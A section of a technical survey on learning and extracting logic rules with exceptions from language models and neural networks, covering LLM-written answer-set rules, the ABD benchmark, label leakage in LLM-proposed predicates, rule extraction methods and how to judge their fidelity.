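*Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for an existing system that answers questions about images with an answer set program. The system turns a question such as "Is there a small green cube in the scene?" into a series of steps, and the program has rules for each kind of step. When a new kind of question comes up, someone has to add rules for it.

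To test whether a language model could do this, they took a correct program of 56 to 72 rules, deleted every rule for one kind of step, and asked the model to restore the missing ability from at most ten examples. A solver checked each suggestion, and the model got a chance to repair three kinds of error or had its suggestion rejected:

- **Invalid syntax.** One rule contained the symbol ∀ ("for all"), which the solver does not accept.
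- **A wrong answer to the current question.** One rule for checking any attribute of an object also required the object to be burnt.
- **A conflict with an earlier example.** One rule answered the new question correctly but made the program derive both "yes" and "no" for an old one.

With Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the five models, the repaired programs averaged 99.9% accuracy on photographs, 100% on generated scenes and 98.5% on maps of transit networks. The averages for weaker models are harder to interpret, because they include the damaged program's accuracy whenever a repair failed. Mistral Large averaged 87% on the transit maps, although it produced no useful rules for more than half of the deleted steps.

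The format allows `not`, so the rules can have exceptions. Eiter and colleagues also asked the models for new predicates, including one for an object with no relations to any other object. One could write it as `isolated(X) :- object(X), not related(X)`. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral Large all defined this predicate correctly. The facts about the images came from the datasets, so these results do not include errors in recognising objects.

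The table shows who or what does each job in the five systems.

| System | Vocabulary | Facts | Rules | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Language model | Language model | MAXSYNTH | No |
| Balek and colleagues | Language model or user | Language model | Action-rule miner | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Language model | Prolog | Aleph | Inside invented predicates |
| Wüst and colleagues | Vision-language model | Vision-language model | Program search | Yes |
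| Eiter and colleagues | Existing program | Datasets | Language model | Yes |

### Finding the exceptions to a default

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well language models define exceptions. It gives a model a default rule and several small "worlds" in which some objects violate the rule. The model has to write one definition of abnormality that makes the default consistent with the facts in every world, while marking as few objects as possible as abnormal.

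The predicates in ABD are meaningless letters, so this invented example uses ordinary words. The default is that anyone who supervises a trainee has a licence, unless they are abnormal. In one world, Ana supervises a trainee but has no licence, and in another, the same is true of Carl. If both report to a manager, the rule "anyone who reports to a manager is abnormal" repairs both worlds. The rule may also cover people who do have a licence, and these are unnecessary exceptions. Calling everyone abnormal would always restore consistency, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a rule is good.

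The benchmark has 600 problems, typically with six to nine worlds of 9 to 12 objects each. All the facts are known in 195 problems, and some are missing in the rest. In 243 of the problems with missing facts, the definition has to work for at least one way of filling the gaps, and in the other 162 it has to work for all of them. Batzoglou then tests each definition on five new worlds. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

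| Model | Definitions that work | Extra exceptions per world | Symbols in the definition | Definitions that work on fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 1.05 | 15 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 1.30 | 12 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 1.55 | 11 | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 1.51 | 11 | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 1.25 | 22 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 0.42 | 66 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 3.04 | 7 | 19% |

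Extra exceptions are those beyond the minimum a solver needs when it can pick the abnormal objects separately in each world. There may be no single definition that reaches this minimum, so the column somewhat overstates the models' shortfall.

GPT-5.4 had the fewest unnecessary exceptions, but only a quarter of its definitions worked on fresh worlds, and they were about six times as long as Grok 4.1 Fast's. Batzoglou interprets the long definitions as lists of special cases that fit the worlds in the prompt. Even definitions that worked on both sets of worlds typically had about one more unnecessary exception per world on the fresh worlds than on those in the prompt.

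Batzoglou queried the models between January and March 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are out of date. Rule learners can also fit chance patterns in their data, and FOLD-SE-M uses its tail parameter to limit this. ABD has no such mechanism, though its prompt asks for simple definitions. The meaningless letters prevent a model from using what it already knows. Given the words "bird" and "flies", a language model can suggest penguins as an exception without any data.

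### Where errors enter

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Eiter and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, but note that the output can still vary. Accuracy also changed when Wüst and colleagues switched from random sampling to always taking the most likely word, falling from 71% to 67% with one model and rising from 69% to 71% with another.

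Errors in a language model's answers add up when a rule has several conditions. If the model evaluates each of three conditions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, all three are correct for only 86% of texts. A rule learner can then treat the errors as exceptions to the rule. Taking the majority of three answers to each question would reduce random errors, but it would not help if the model misapplies the predicate in the same way every time.

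A language model can also propose a predicate that contains the label. For the food recalls, where the task was to predict the hazard category, GPT-4o proposed the feature `hazard_type`. Its association with the correct category was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Balek and colleagues describe it as the model's attempt to predict the category directly. For the bank customers, GPT-4o proposed `intent_category`, with values such as `activate_my_card`. A rule that uses these features is short and accurate but explains nothing, much like NeSyViT's rule that an image shows a bathroom if the bathroom neuron is active. People would probably still rate such features as highly relevant.

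A feature can be strongly associated with the label without containing it. Racial slurs, for example, are a good reason to classify a sentence as hate speech. The strongest feature for the food recalls was `company_name`, at 0.87. The measure tends to be too high for features with many rare values, because a company that appears only once is always matched with a single category. Someone therefore has to read the question behind each feature and check whether answering it means giving the label.

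The label can also leak into the predicates through the text. In Yang and colleagues' data, each description ends with the label, and the Translator reads it with the rest. This matters little when the text states outright that a shoe is expensive, but when the text is vaguer, a model that has just read the label "suitable for business" might be more likely to call the shoe formal.

Errors can also arise because the model has to answer "yes" or "no" even when the text gives no evidence, for example when an abstract doesn't indicate whether a study is replicable. Even a feature with a clear meaning can measure something else. Llama 2's judgements about grammar errors in the Czech articles correlated only weakly (0.14) with those of LanguageTool, a grammar checker. They correlated more strongly with the jury's grades (0.22), whereas LanguageTool's did not correlate with the grades. Llama 2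 may have been responding to the general quality of the abstract. If so, a rule with the condition "no grammar errors" would be useful for prediction but misleading as advice.

Missing facts are as harmful as invented ones in rules with exceptions, because negation as failure treats every omitted fact as false. Some of the vision-language models listed "small" and "large" among the relevant properties but often failed to record the size of individual objects. `not large(X)` would then be true of many large objects. Wüst and colleagues solved this by asking about size in separate questions, after which one model reached 96% accuracy on the generated scenes. Requiring the model to answer "yes", "no" or "not stated" for every predicate would at least distinguish denials from omissions.

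### Whose verdicts the rules describe

All five systems learn from labels that come from people, public records or rules that researchers wrote, so the learned rules describe those labels and not the language model's own judgments. For example, under Balek and colleagues' rules, making the work more replicable gets a Czech article a better grade, but making it less replicable gets a coronavirus paper more citations. Llama 2 filled in the replicability feature for both datasets, so the difference must come from the articles and their labels, and is not evidence that Llama 2 favors replicability in only one case.

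Consider an invented rule about hate speech:

```
hateful(X) :- slur(X), not quoted(X).
```

If people labelled the posts, the rule means that they make an exception for posts that only quote a slur. The rule would be the same even if the language model that supplied the facts would classify every such post as hateful. To learn about the model, one would prompt it to classify each post as hateful or not and use its answers as the labels. One could then measure the rules' fidelity to the model. The exception for quotations would appear only if the model's classifications followed it. The rules could also reveal an unintended exception, such as leniency towards posts in formal language.

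High fidelity would still not show that the model reaches its verdicts this way, particularly if the same model supplies the facts. A negative overall assessment of an article may lead the model to label it both "bad" and "not rigorous". The rule `bad(X) :- not rigorous(X)` would then match its verdicts closely, even if rigour played no part in them. Having people or another model supply the facts would reduce this risk. One could also edit the text itself, for example by removing the quotation marks around a slur, and ask the model for a new verdict.

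## Deriving rules from the weights and checking defaults against activations

Rules fitted to binarized activations can match a network's outputs without reflecting how it computes them. Three other kinds of method stay closer to the computation. One derives rules from the network's weights, another checks a proposed default against its activations, and a third designs the network so that its weights can be converted into rules.

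### Sound extraction

In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) present a method for extracting rules that contain `not` and prove that it is sound. Extraction is sound if every conclusion of the rules is also a conclusion of the network. It is complete if the rules reproduce all of the network's conclusions. A sound and complete set of rules has 100% fidelity on every possible input, not only on test cases.

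Suppose a loan is approved when a neuron is active. The neuron's inputs are each 0 or 1, with weights of +3 for a steady income, +2 for savings and −4 for arrears, and it becomes active when the weighted sum exceeds 1.

| Applicant has | Sum without arrears | Sum with arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −4 |
| Savings | 2 | −2 |
| Income | 3 | −1 |
| Income and savings | 5 | 1 |

Only three of the eight sums exceed 1, and none of them involves arrears. The neuron is therefore equivalent to

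```
approve(X) :- income(X), not arrears(X).
approve(X) :- savings(X), not arrears(X).
```

The negative weight becomes a `not` because arrears can only lower the sum. The strength of the exception depends on the threshold. If the neuron became active at any sum above 0, arrears would still block an applicant who has only an income or only savings, but no longer one who has both.

Garcez and colleagues reduce the search by ordering the input combinations. In the example, adding income or savings never lowers the sum. An applicant with income, savings and arrears has a sum of only 1, which is too low for approval, so that one test rules out all four combinations with arrears. Savings alone are enough for approval, so savings plus income must be too. In total, four tests settle all eight combinations.

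The method is sound and complete for what Garcez and colleagues call regular networks, which are roughly those where each input pushes the output in only one direction. A single neuron always has this property, since each input has just one weight. In larger networks, an input may raise the output through one hidden neuron and lower it through another. For such networks, they extract rules from the regular parts and combine them.

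Negation can cause errors when the rules for different neurons are combined. Suppose a hidden neuron `h` blocks the output, and the rules for `h` miss one combination that activates it. Negation as failure makes `not h` true for that combination, so the program draws a conclusion that the network does not. Incomplete rules for an exception can therefore make the main rule unsound. Garcez and colleagues prove that their method of combining rules avoids such errors, but they claim only soundness for these networks, not completeness.

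The weights from hidden neurons to outputs can also encode exceptions. In CILP, a related system that builds a network from a logic program, each hidden neuron stands for one rule. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) extends CILP with negative weights from hidden neurons to outputs, which let one rule override another. An abnormality predicate has a similar effect.

The example assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* makes a similar assumption about the units inside a network. The assumption held in the trained networks it examined, but those networks had been built from existing rules. Thrun's validity interval analysis instead checks rules over ranges of values. If income is at least 0.8 and arrears at most 0.2, the loan neuron's sum is at least 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the first rule holds throughout that range. If arrears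 can be as high as 0.4, the sum can fall to 0.8 and the rule is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### The cost of exactness

Exact extraction becomes impractical as networks grow. NeSyFOLD's 512 filters have 2^512 possible combinations of 1s and 0s. Ordering the combinations reduces the search, but there can still be too many rules. For example, describing a neuron that becomes active when at least 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs are on takes 184,756 ordinary rules, one for each choice of ten inputs.

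In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler study the most direct approach, which is to run the network on every combination of inputs and then simplify the resulting rules. In one of their examples, a small network's output is active for p alone and for p together with q. Writing one rule per combination gives `out :- p, not q` and `out :- p, q`. The `not q` appears only because the cases are listed separately, so the two rules simplify to `out :- p`.

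They also tested the simplification on the MONK's problems, a standard set of artificial classification tasks with 432 possible cases each. The full table for the first problem reduced to four rules, but the second needed 104, mainly because of how they encoded the attributes.

Even an exact extraction may not settle what the exceptions are. Lehmann and colleagues prove that if a program without negation can reproduce a network's behaviour, there is exactly one such program with no redundant rules. With negation, there can be several. These two programs, for example, are equivalent:

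```
x :- a, not b.          x :- a, not c.
x :- b, not c.          x :- b, not a.
x :- c, not a.          x :- c, not b.
```

Both programs conclude `x` whenever the three inputs are not all the same. In the left program, b is an exception to the default about a, while in the right program, c is. A network that computes this function depends on all three inputs, and its outputs give no reason to prefer either program as a description of it.

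### Checking whether typical Cs are Ds

Laura Giordano, Daniele Theseider Dupré and colleagues start with a proposed default and check it against the network. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (2020) applies this to multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. Each chosen unit stands for a concept, and an input belongs to the concept if the unit's activation is not zero. The more strongly an input activates the unit, the more typical it is of the concept. The default "typical Cs are Ds" is true if all the most typical inputs for C belong to D.

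Suppose a network has units for "bird", "penguin" and "flies", with these activations:

| Input | Bird | Penguin | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Emperor penguin | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bat | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

"Typical birds fly" is true because the robin and the sparrow share the top rank for "bird" and both activate "flies", even though the penguin makes "All birds fly" false. "Typical penguins fly" is also false. The default about birds can be true without listing its exceptions, whereas a program from FOLD-SE-M lists them.

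The result applies only to the inputs tested. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) describes the ranking as a model of the network's behaviour on the inputs considered. Adding an ostrich with 0.95 for "bird" and 0 for "flies" would make "typical birds fly" false. Because activations are continuous, ties are rare and the top rank will often contain a single input, so one odd image can determine whether a default holds. The check also doesn't show that one unit influences the other, since two units can be active on the same inputs for separate reasons.

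*From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021) also uses the network's weights, treating each connection as a weighted default. In its example, flying counts 20 towards being a typical bird, and two other properties count 50 each. Reddy has all three properties and scores 120. Opus has all but flying and scores 100, so Reddy is the more typical bird. For the weighted defaults to fit a network, the ranking by score has to match the ranking by activation. The two always match for an ordinary neuron, because its activation rises with its weighted sum.

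This translation keeps the network's weights but produces a weighted default for every connection. For a network with a million connections, the million defaults are no easier to read than the weights.

*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022) uses an answer set solver to reason about a network from such weighted defaults, with activations restricted to a finite number of values. This requires no list of sample inputs, but the rounding makes the result approximate. The solver verified a typicality property of the output unit in networks trained on the MONK's problems. These problems are small enough that one could also run the network on all 432 cases, so the experiments are weak evidence that the method would work on large networks.

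### Absence rules in a language model

Some components of language models behave much like defaults with exceptions. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. At each position in a text, a head takes a weighted average over the tokens (words or pieces of words) up to that point, with weights that add up to 1. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each head's output into features, then looked for the tokens that activate each feature.

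One feature in the first layer becomes active at the end of web addresses, when the current token is "com" and "://" appeared earlier. It responds much less if "twitter" also appeared. Written as a default rule, this is

```
active(X) :- earlier(X,'://'), current(X,'com'), not earlier(X,'twitter').
```

Friedman and colleagues call the part about "twitter" an absence rule. They found it using two scores calculated from the model's weights. The attention score measures how strongly "com" attends to an earlier token, and the value score measures how much that token then contributes to the feature.

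| Earlier token | Attention score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

"Twitter" suppresses the feature mostly by drawing attention away from "://". Suppose "://" normally gets 60% of the attention and so contributes 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071. If "twitter" takes half of that share, the total is 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.034. Nearly all of the drop comes from the lost attention, and only 0.002 from the negative value of "twitter". This is closer to an exception than the arrears in the loan example, which offset the contribution of income without changing it.

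The suppression is gradual, however, whereas an exception in a logic program either applies or doesn't. For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the suppressing token to the start of texts that fit the rule, and the feature's activation fell further with more copies.

Absence rules seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues found a suppressing token or feature for most of the features they examined, and for a larger share in later layers. For the first layer, they report the share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Between 5% and 25% of texts that fit a rule also contain the suppressor, so these exceptions matter in ordinary text.

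### How well the attention rules fit

Friedman and colleagues measured the fit by using rules to predict whether a feature is active. They report precision (the share of predicted activations that occur) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict) as curves, without exact figures. Choosing rules by their measured influence on the feature, rather than by the size of the scores, gives higher recall with fewer rules but lower precision. About 100 rules describe most features well, but the fit is worse in later layers.

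These results cover rules in which tokens activate a feature, but not the absence rules. The test also contains few cases where an exception would matter. Its positive examples are the texts that activate a feature most, and its negative examples are random texts that don't activate it. A random text is unlikely to contain "://", "com" and "twitter" together. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such negative examples rarely resemble the positive ones, which makes precision look better than it is. A fairer test would include texts that match the rule but don't activate the feature.

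The search is also incomplete. Friedman and colleagues consider 10,000 pairs of input features for each output feature, out of about 604 million that the dictionary's 24,576 entries can form. They look for suppressors of only the highest-scoring pair. Their rules mostly leave out token positions and combinations of several features, and they do not cover the feed-forward layers, the transformer's other main component. Rules about presence or absence also cannot express how some features depend on counts, such as one that responds more strongly the more often "games" appears.

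### Networks whose weights become rules

Another option is to train a neural DNF model, in which one layer learns "and" and the next learns "or". Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, define the output of an "and" neuron as

```
y = tanh( Σ w_i · x_i + max|w_i| − Σ |w_i| )
```

Each input x_i is 1 for true or −1 for false, and a positive y counts as true. A positive weight requires its input to be true, and a negative weight requires it to be false. If all these conditions hold, the sum inside the brackets equals the largest absolute weight. Breaking condition i lowers the sum by 2|w_i|. If all the weights are 6 or −6, breaking any one condition takes the sum from 6 to −6, so the neuron computes an exact "and" of the conditions.

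Dropping the small weights and setting the rest to 6 or −6 can change what a neuron computes. Suppose the trained weights are 6 for a, −2 for b and −2 for c. With a true and b and c false, the sum is 6. It is still 2 if only one of b and c is true, but −2 if both are. The neuron is therefore equivalent to a default whose exception needs two conditions:

```
x :- a, not ab1.
ab1 :- b, c.
```

Conversion gives either `x :- a, not b, not c` or `x :- a`, depending on the cut-off. The first rule is wrong when exactly one of b and c is true, and the second is wrong when both are true. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) similarly attributes the loss to conversion discarding the differences in importance that unequal weights represent. Replacing the largest weight in the formula with the smallest makes every condition necessary but makes training harder.

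*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* instead splits such neurons into smaller ones before conversion. In the example, the neurons `x :- a, not b` and `x :- a, not c` together reproduce the original exactly. The paper reports that splitting brings the rules' performance closer to the network's.

Baugh and colleagues measured the loss from conversion on two tasks: identifying bird species from attributes that people had recorded, such as crown colour, and identifying the kinds of anomaly in space shuttle reports from the words they contain. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The bird score falls if the rules give more than one species, and the report score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

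| Task | Network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bird species | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 bird species | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 50 bird species | 1.000 | 0.636 |
| 100 bird species | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| 200 bird species | 1.000 | 0.225 |
| 3 kinds of anomaly | 0.745 | 0.754 |
| 10 kinds of anomaly | 0.391 | 0.362 |
| 22 kinds of anomaly | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The network identifies all 200 bird species perfectly, but the rules extracted from it make errors. Baugh and colleagues attribute these errors to the conversion, which fails to keep the classes mutually exclusive when there are many. The task is easier than it sounds because they cleaned the data so that all images of a species have the same attributes. FastLAS, the rule learner in some of the earlier systems, learned perfect rules directly from these attributes for up to 100 species but ran out of memory at 200.

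On the reports with 22 kinds of anomaly, converting the neural DNF model to rules did not lower its score, but the score was already low. The model reached about 0.45 early in training, compared with 0.545 for an ordinary network, and then declined as training made its neurons behave more like logical operations. A small gap between the network's score and the rules' score can therefore mean that performance was lost before conversion.

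### Conversion without loss

*Logic of Hypotheses* avoids the conversion loss by using Gödel logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. Rounding the inputs before applying a formula gives the same answer as rounding the result, as long as no value is exactly 0.5. For "a and not b" with a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the result is min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7, which rounds to 1. Rounding the inputs first also gives min(1, 1) = 1.

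Some other designs multiply the values, so rounding before or after multiplying can give different results. For "a and b" with values of 0.6 and 0.7, the product is 0.42, which rounds to 0, but rounding first gives 1 × 1 = 1.

The network learns which option to use from each pair of brackets in a formula such as `[a, b] and not [c, d]`. Each option has a weight between 0 and 1, and exactly one option in each pair of brackets has a weight above 0.5. The formula with those options gives the same answers as the trained network, rounded to true or false, on every input. A user could therefore specify a default with an exception in advance and let training fill in the predicates.

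On 12 standard tabular datasets, the rules had an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for ordinary neural networks. Most of the shortfall came from the two tasks with the most classes. On letter recognition, which has 26 classes, the rules scored 0.77 and the ordinary networks 0.93. A rival design, MLLP, scored 0.87 before conversion to rules and 0.84 afterwards, so lossless conversion produced only slightly better rules on average.

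The advantage was larger on boards where handwritten digits stood for noughts and crosses. DLN, the rival that failed after conversion, fell from 0.96 to 0.37. The best version of the lossless model scored 0.97 on the images, and its formulas scored 0.99 on boards with the correct symbols. In four of the 30 runs, it found the exact rule for when X has won. The guarantee covers only the logical layers, not the convolutional network that classifies the digits.

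### Predicates from any layer

In the layer the user chooses, *NEUROLOGIC* finds neurons that are more active on one class than the others. It gives each neuron the threshold with the highest purity, which is the share of the class's inputs at or above the threshold plus the share of other inputs below it. If 90% of sad tweets and 20% of other tweets reach a neuron's threshold, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A useless neuron scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2. A decision-tree learner then turns the selected neurons into short rules.

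The main test used DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. It was 80.59% accurate.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rules | 38.92% | 43.70% | 62.84% | 66.92% | 78.89% | 80.58% |

The rules from layer 6 are almost exactly as accurate as the transformer, but the paper does not report their fidelity to it. Two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on as few as 61% of the tweets. On four smaller tasks with simpler networks, fidelity was 90% to 93%. As with NeSyViT, the transformer has nearly finished classifying by the last layer.

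Few of the rules contain negations. *NEUROLOGIC* interprets this as a sign that neurons respond to particular patterns and do not suppress irrelevant ones. But the method selects neurons that are more active on the class in question, so it favours positive conditions. Friedman and colleagues searched specifically for suppression and found it often, though in a different model. The scarcity of negations is therefore only weak evidence that transformers don't use exceptions.

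*NEUROLOGIC* finds which words a predicate responds to by masking one word at a time and checking whether the predicate changes. The predicates for sadness depend on words such as "the" and "of" in the early layers, and on "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last layer. Masking single words links predicates to words more directly than inspecting the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, but it can miss effects that depend on two words together.

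### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it establishes | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Garcez and colleagues | Every conclusion of the rules matches the network | All inputs |
| Typicality check | A default holds for the top-ranked inputs | The inputs tested |
| Friedman and colleagues | Rules predict when a feature is active, with measured precision and recall | A sample of strongly activating and random texts |
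| Neural DNF | Rules match the network once its weights have been converted, but may differ from it as trained | All inputs |
| *Logic of Hypotheses* | The formula matches the logical layers as trained | All inputs |
| *NEUROLOGIC* | Measured accuracy and, on some tasks, fidelity | Test cases |

No method in the table extracts short rules from a large network already in use and guarantees them for all inputs. Garcez and colleagues' method can require too much computation, and the two designs that convert weights into rules require training a new network. The methods applied to existing transformers rely on samples.

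A sample can still support a claim about similar inputs. If the rules and the network agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn photographs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of photographs from the same source. This bound does not apply to photographs from another source, or to combinations of objects that rarely appear in the sample.

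## Testing whether the rules describe the network

The usual evidence that extracted rules describe a network is fidelity, the share of cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Two accurate classifiers agree on most cases even if they reach their answers in entirely different ways, so a fidelity figure means little without an estimate of how much agreement their accuracies alone would produce.

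### How much agreement accuracy guarantees

Let a be the accuracy of the network and b the accuracy of the rules. The network is wrong on a share 1 − a of the cases, and the rules are wrong on a share 1 − b. Agreement is lowest when no case belongs to both groups. The network and the rules then disagree on (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the cases and agree on the remaining a + b − 1. Agreement is highest when the less accurate of the two repeats every mistake of the other. They then differ only on its additional mistakes, a share |a − b|. Fidelity must lie between these limits:

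```
a + b − 1  ≤  fidelity  ≤  1 − |a − b|
```

Padalkar and colleagues report that the network classified bathrooms and bedrooms with 97% accuracy, and NeSyFOLD's rules with 92%. Given these accuracies, fidelity had to be between 89% and 95%, and they measured 93%.

The table shows the same calculation for all seven image sets. The "unrelated mistakes" column gives the fidelity expected if the rules' mistakes were unrelated to the network's and every wrong class were equally likely.

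| Images | Lowest possible | Unrelated mistakes | Highest possible | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 89% | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 78% | 79% | 90% | 85% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 88% | 88% | 96% | 94% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 68% | 71% | 90% | 83% |
| Five kinds of room | 49% | 56% | 79% | 67% |
| Ten kinds of room | 12% | 31% | 72% | 46% |
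| 43 traffic signs | 73% | 74% | 77% | 75% |

On the traffic signs, the two accuracies already limit fidelity to a four-point range, so measuring it adds almost nothing. The ten rooms have the lowest fidelity in the table but the widest possible range, and their reported fidelity is 15 points higher than it would be if the rules and the network made unrelated mistakes. By this measure, the ten rooms provide the strongest evidence of a link between the rules and the network.

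The link may still have little to do with how the network decides, because some photographs are hard for any classifier and some have the wrong label. If a photograph of a bedroom is labelled "bathroom", the network and the rules can both answer "bedroom", and both will be marked wrong. The abstract of *ERIC* reports that the accuracies of its extracted programs correlate with those of the original model. This is even weaker evidence, because a harder set of classes would lower both accuracies whether or not the programs resembled the network.

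### Repeating the network's mistakes

If the rules reproduce the network's mistakes, that is stronger evidence that they describe the network than overall agreement is. Any competent classifier will label most bathrooms correctly, but two unrelated classifiers are less likely to mistake the same kitchen for a bathroom.

With two classes, one can calculate this agreement from figures that papers already report, because two wrong answers must be the same:

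```
share that both get wrong = (1 + fidelity − a − b) / 2
```

For NeSyFOLD's bathrooms and bedrooms, this gives (1 + 0.93 − 0.97 − 0.92) / 2 = 0.02. The network is wrong on 3% of the photographs, so the rules repeat about two thirds of its mistakes, or 40 out of 60 on the test set of 2,000 photographs. The rules also make about 120 mistakes that the network does not. The reported figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the true share of repeated mistakes could be anywhere from a half to nine tenths.

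ERIC's figures allow the same calculation for two other tasks. On the portraits that Ngan and colleagues classified as male or female, the network was 93.0% accurate, the rules were 87.3% accurate and fidelity was 91.1%. The third row is for the chest X-ray classifier whose rules a clinician edited.

| Task | System | Network's mistakes that the rules repeat | Expected if mistakes were unrelated |
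|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | NeSyFOLD | 67% | 8% |
| Male, female | ERIC | 77% | 13% |
| Pleural effusion, healthy | ERIC | 99% | 6% |

These shares are far above the level expected from unrelated mistakes, but that is a weak baseline, because hard and mislabelled images lead different classifiers to make the same mistakes. A second network, trained separately on the same images, would provide a better comparison. If it also repeated 40 of the first network's 60 mistakes, the rules would be no closer to the first network than any other good classifier is.

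With more than two classes, the rules and the network can both be wrong in different ways, so the published figures no longer determine what share of the network's mistakes the rules repeat. On the ten rooms, it could be anywhere from 13% to 57%. A paper would have to report this number directly.

### True labels or the network's answers

The difference between the two systems may come partly from what the rule learner was trained to predict. Ngan and colleagues state that ERIC's learner learns from each image's binarized activations paired with the network's own output. If the network classifies a kitchen as a bathroom, the learner's target is "bathroom".

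The NeSyFOLD papers describe the activation table in detail but do not specify whether each row is labelled with the true class or the network's prediction. There is good indirect evidence that it is the true class. In the group's later experiments, rules extracted from a network that could not classify at all were still accurate, and they agreed with the network on only 3% of traffic signs. Rules learned from the network's predictions would have reproduced those predictions. In NeSyViT, Padalkar and Gupta remove the classification layer before training, so the modified transformer produces no class predictions from which rules could be learned.

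The choice can determine whether a program contains exceptions. In the earlier example of six bedrooms and four living rooms, the learner used the true labels and found that an image is a bedroom if filter 12 is active, unless filter 40 is too, with filter 7 as an exception to that exception. Suppose the network ignores filter 40 and calls every image that activates filter 12 a bedroom. It then gets two living rooms wrong. From the network's answers, the learner would produce only

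```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 12(X).
```

This rule describes the network exactly. The program with exceptions is more accurate than the network but matches its output on only eight of the ten images. Both of its exceptions draw a distinction the network never makes.

True labels are the wrong choice for learning rules that explain a network, because the learner then searches for rules that correct the network instead of describing it. They do suit a combined model, which is supposed to be right. Anyone with the code could check how much this matters by replacing the true labels in the table with the network's predictions and running the learner again. An exception that appears only with true labels probably reflects the data rather than the network's behavior.

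The problem is harder to see in the rules for the ten rooms, because Padalkar and colleagues learned them only from the images the network was most confident about. Networks are usually right when they are confident, so the network's answers nearly match the true labels on these images. But this selection also removes most of the borderline images, where an exception would be most likely to change the answer.

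### Different rules with the same answers

Even rules that match a network perfectly may be only one of several sets that do. Padalkar and Gupta print two programs for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens in the NeSyViT paper, shown here with the long names cut short:

```
bedroom  :- bed1.                  bedroom  :- not shower_screen1.
bathroom :- not water_cooler1.     bathroom :- not refrigerator1.
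kitchen  :- refrigerator2.         kitchen  :- not bathtub1_mirror1.
```

The left program identifies a bedroom by an active neuron, and the right program by an inactive one. Padalkar and Gupta do not say whether both come from the same trained transformer. They ran each experiment five times with new random splits of the images, so the programs may come from different runs.

A single network could produce both kinds of rule. Suppose it has these two neurons:

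| Room | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 |
| Bathroom | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The rules `bedroom :- a` and `bedroom :- not b` both separate the bedrooms perfectly, so the learner scores them equally and has to pick one arbitrarily. But the first suggests that the network classifies a room as a bedroom only if it shows some sign of being one, while the second suggests that every room is a bedroom by default, with bathrooms and kitchens as exceptions. Only an unusual image can distinguish the two rules, such as a hallway that activates neither neuron or a studio flat that activates both.

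Redundant filters increase the number of equivalent rule sets. One of NeSyFOLD's rule sets for bathrooms and bedrooms used seven filters labelled "bed". If seven such filters were interchangeable, a program with a bed condition in three places would have 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 versions that classify every image the same way. Grouping similar filters, as Padalkar and Gupta do in NeSyFOLD-G, should remove many of these versions.

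### Stability across runs

If the rules described something definite in the network, repeating the extraction should produce similar rules. The published figures do not measure whether it does. For NeSyFOLD on bathrooms and bedrooms, the rules use 16 different filters, give or take 2, over five runs. That count could be the same even if each run used completely different filters.

The NeSyViT results show that such figures can reveal little. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the reported values are 99% accuracy, three rules, three different predicates and a size of three, with no variation over the five runs. Both printed programs match these values.

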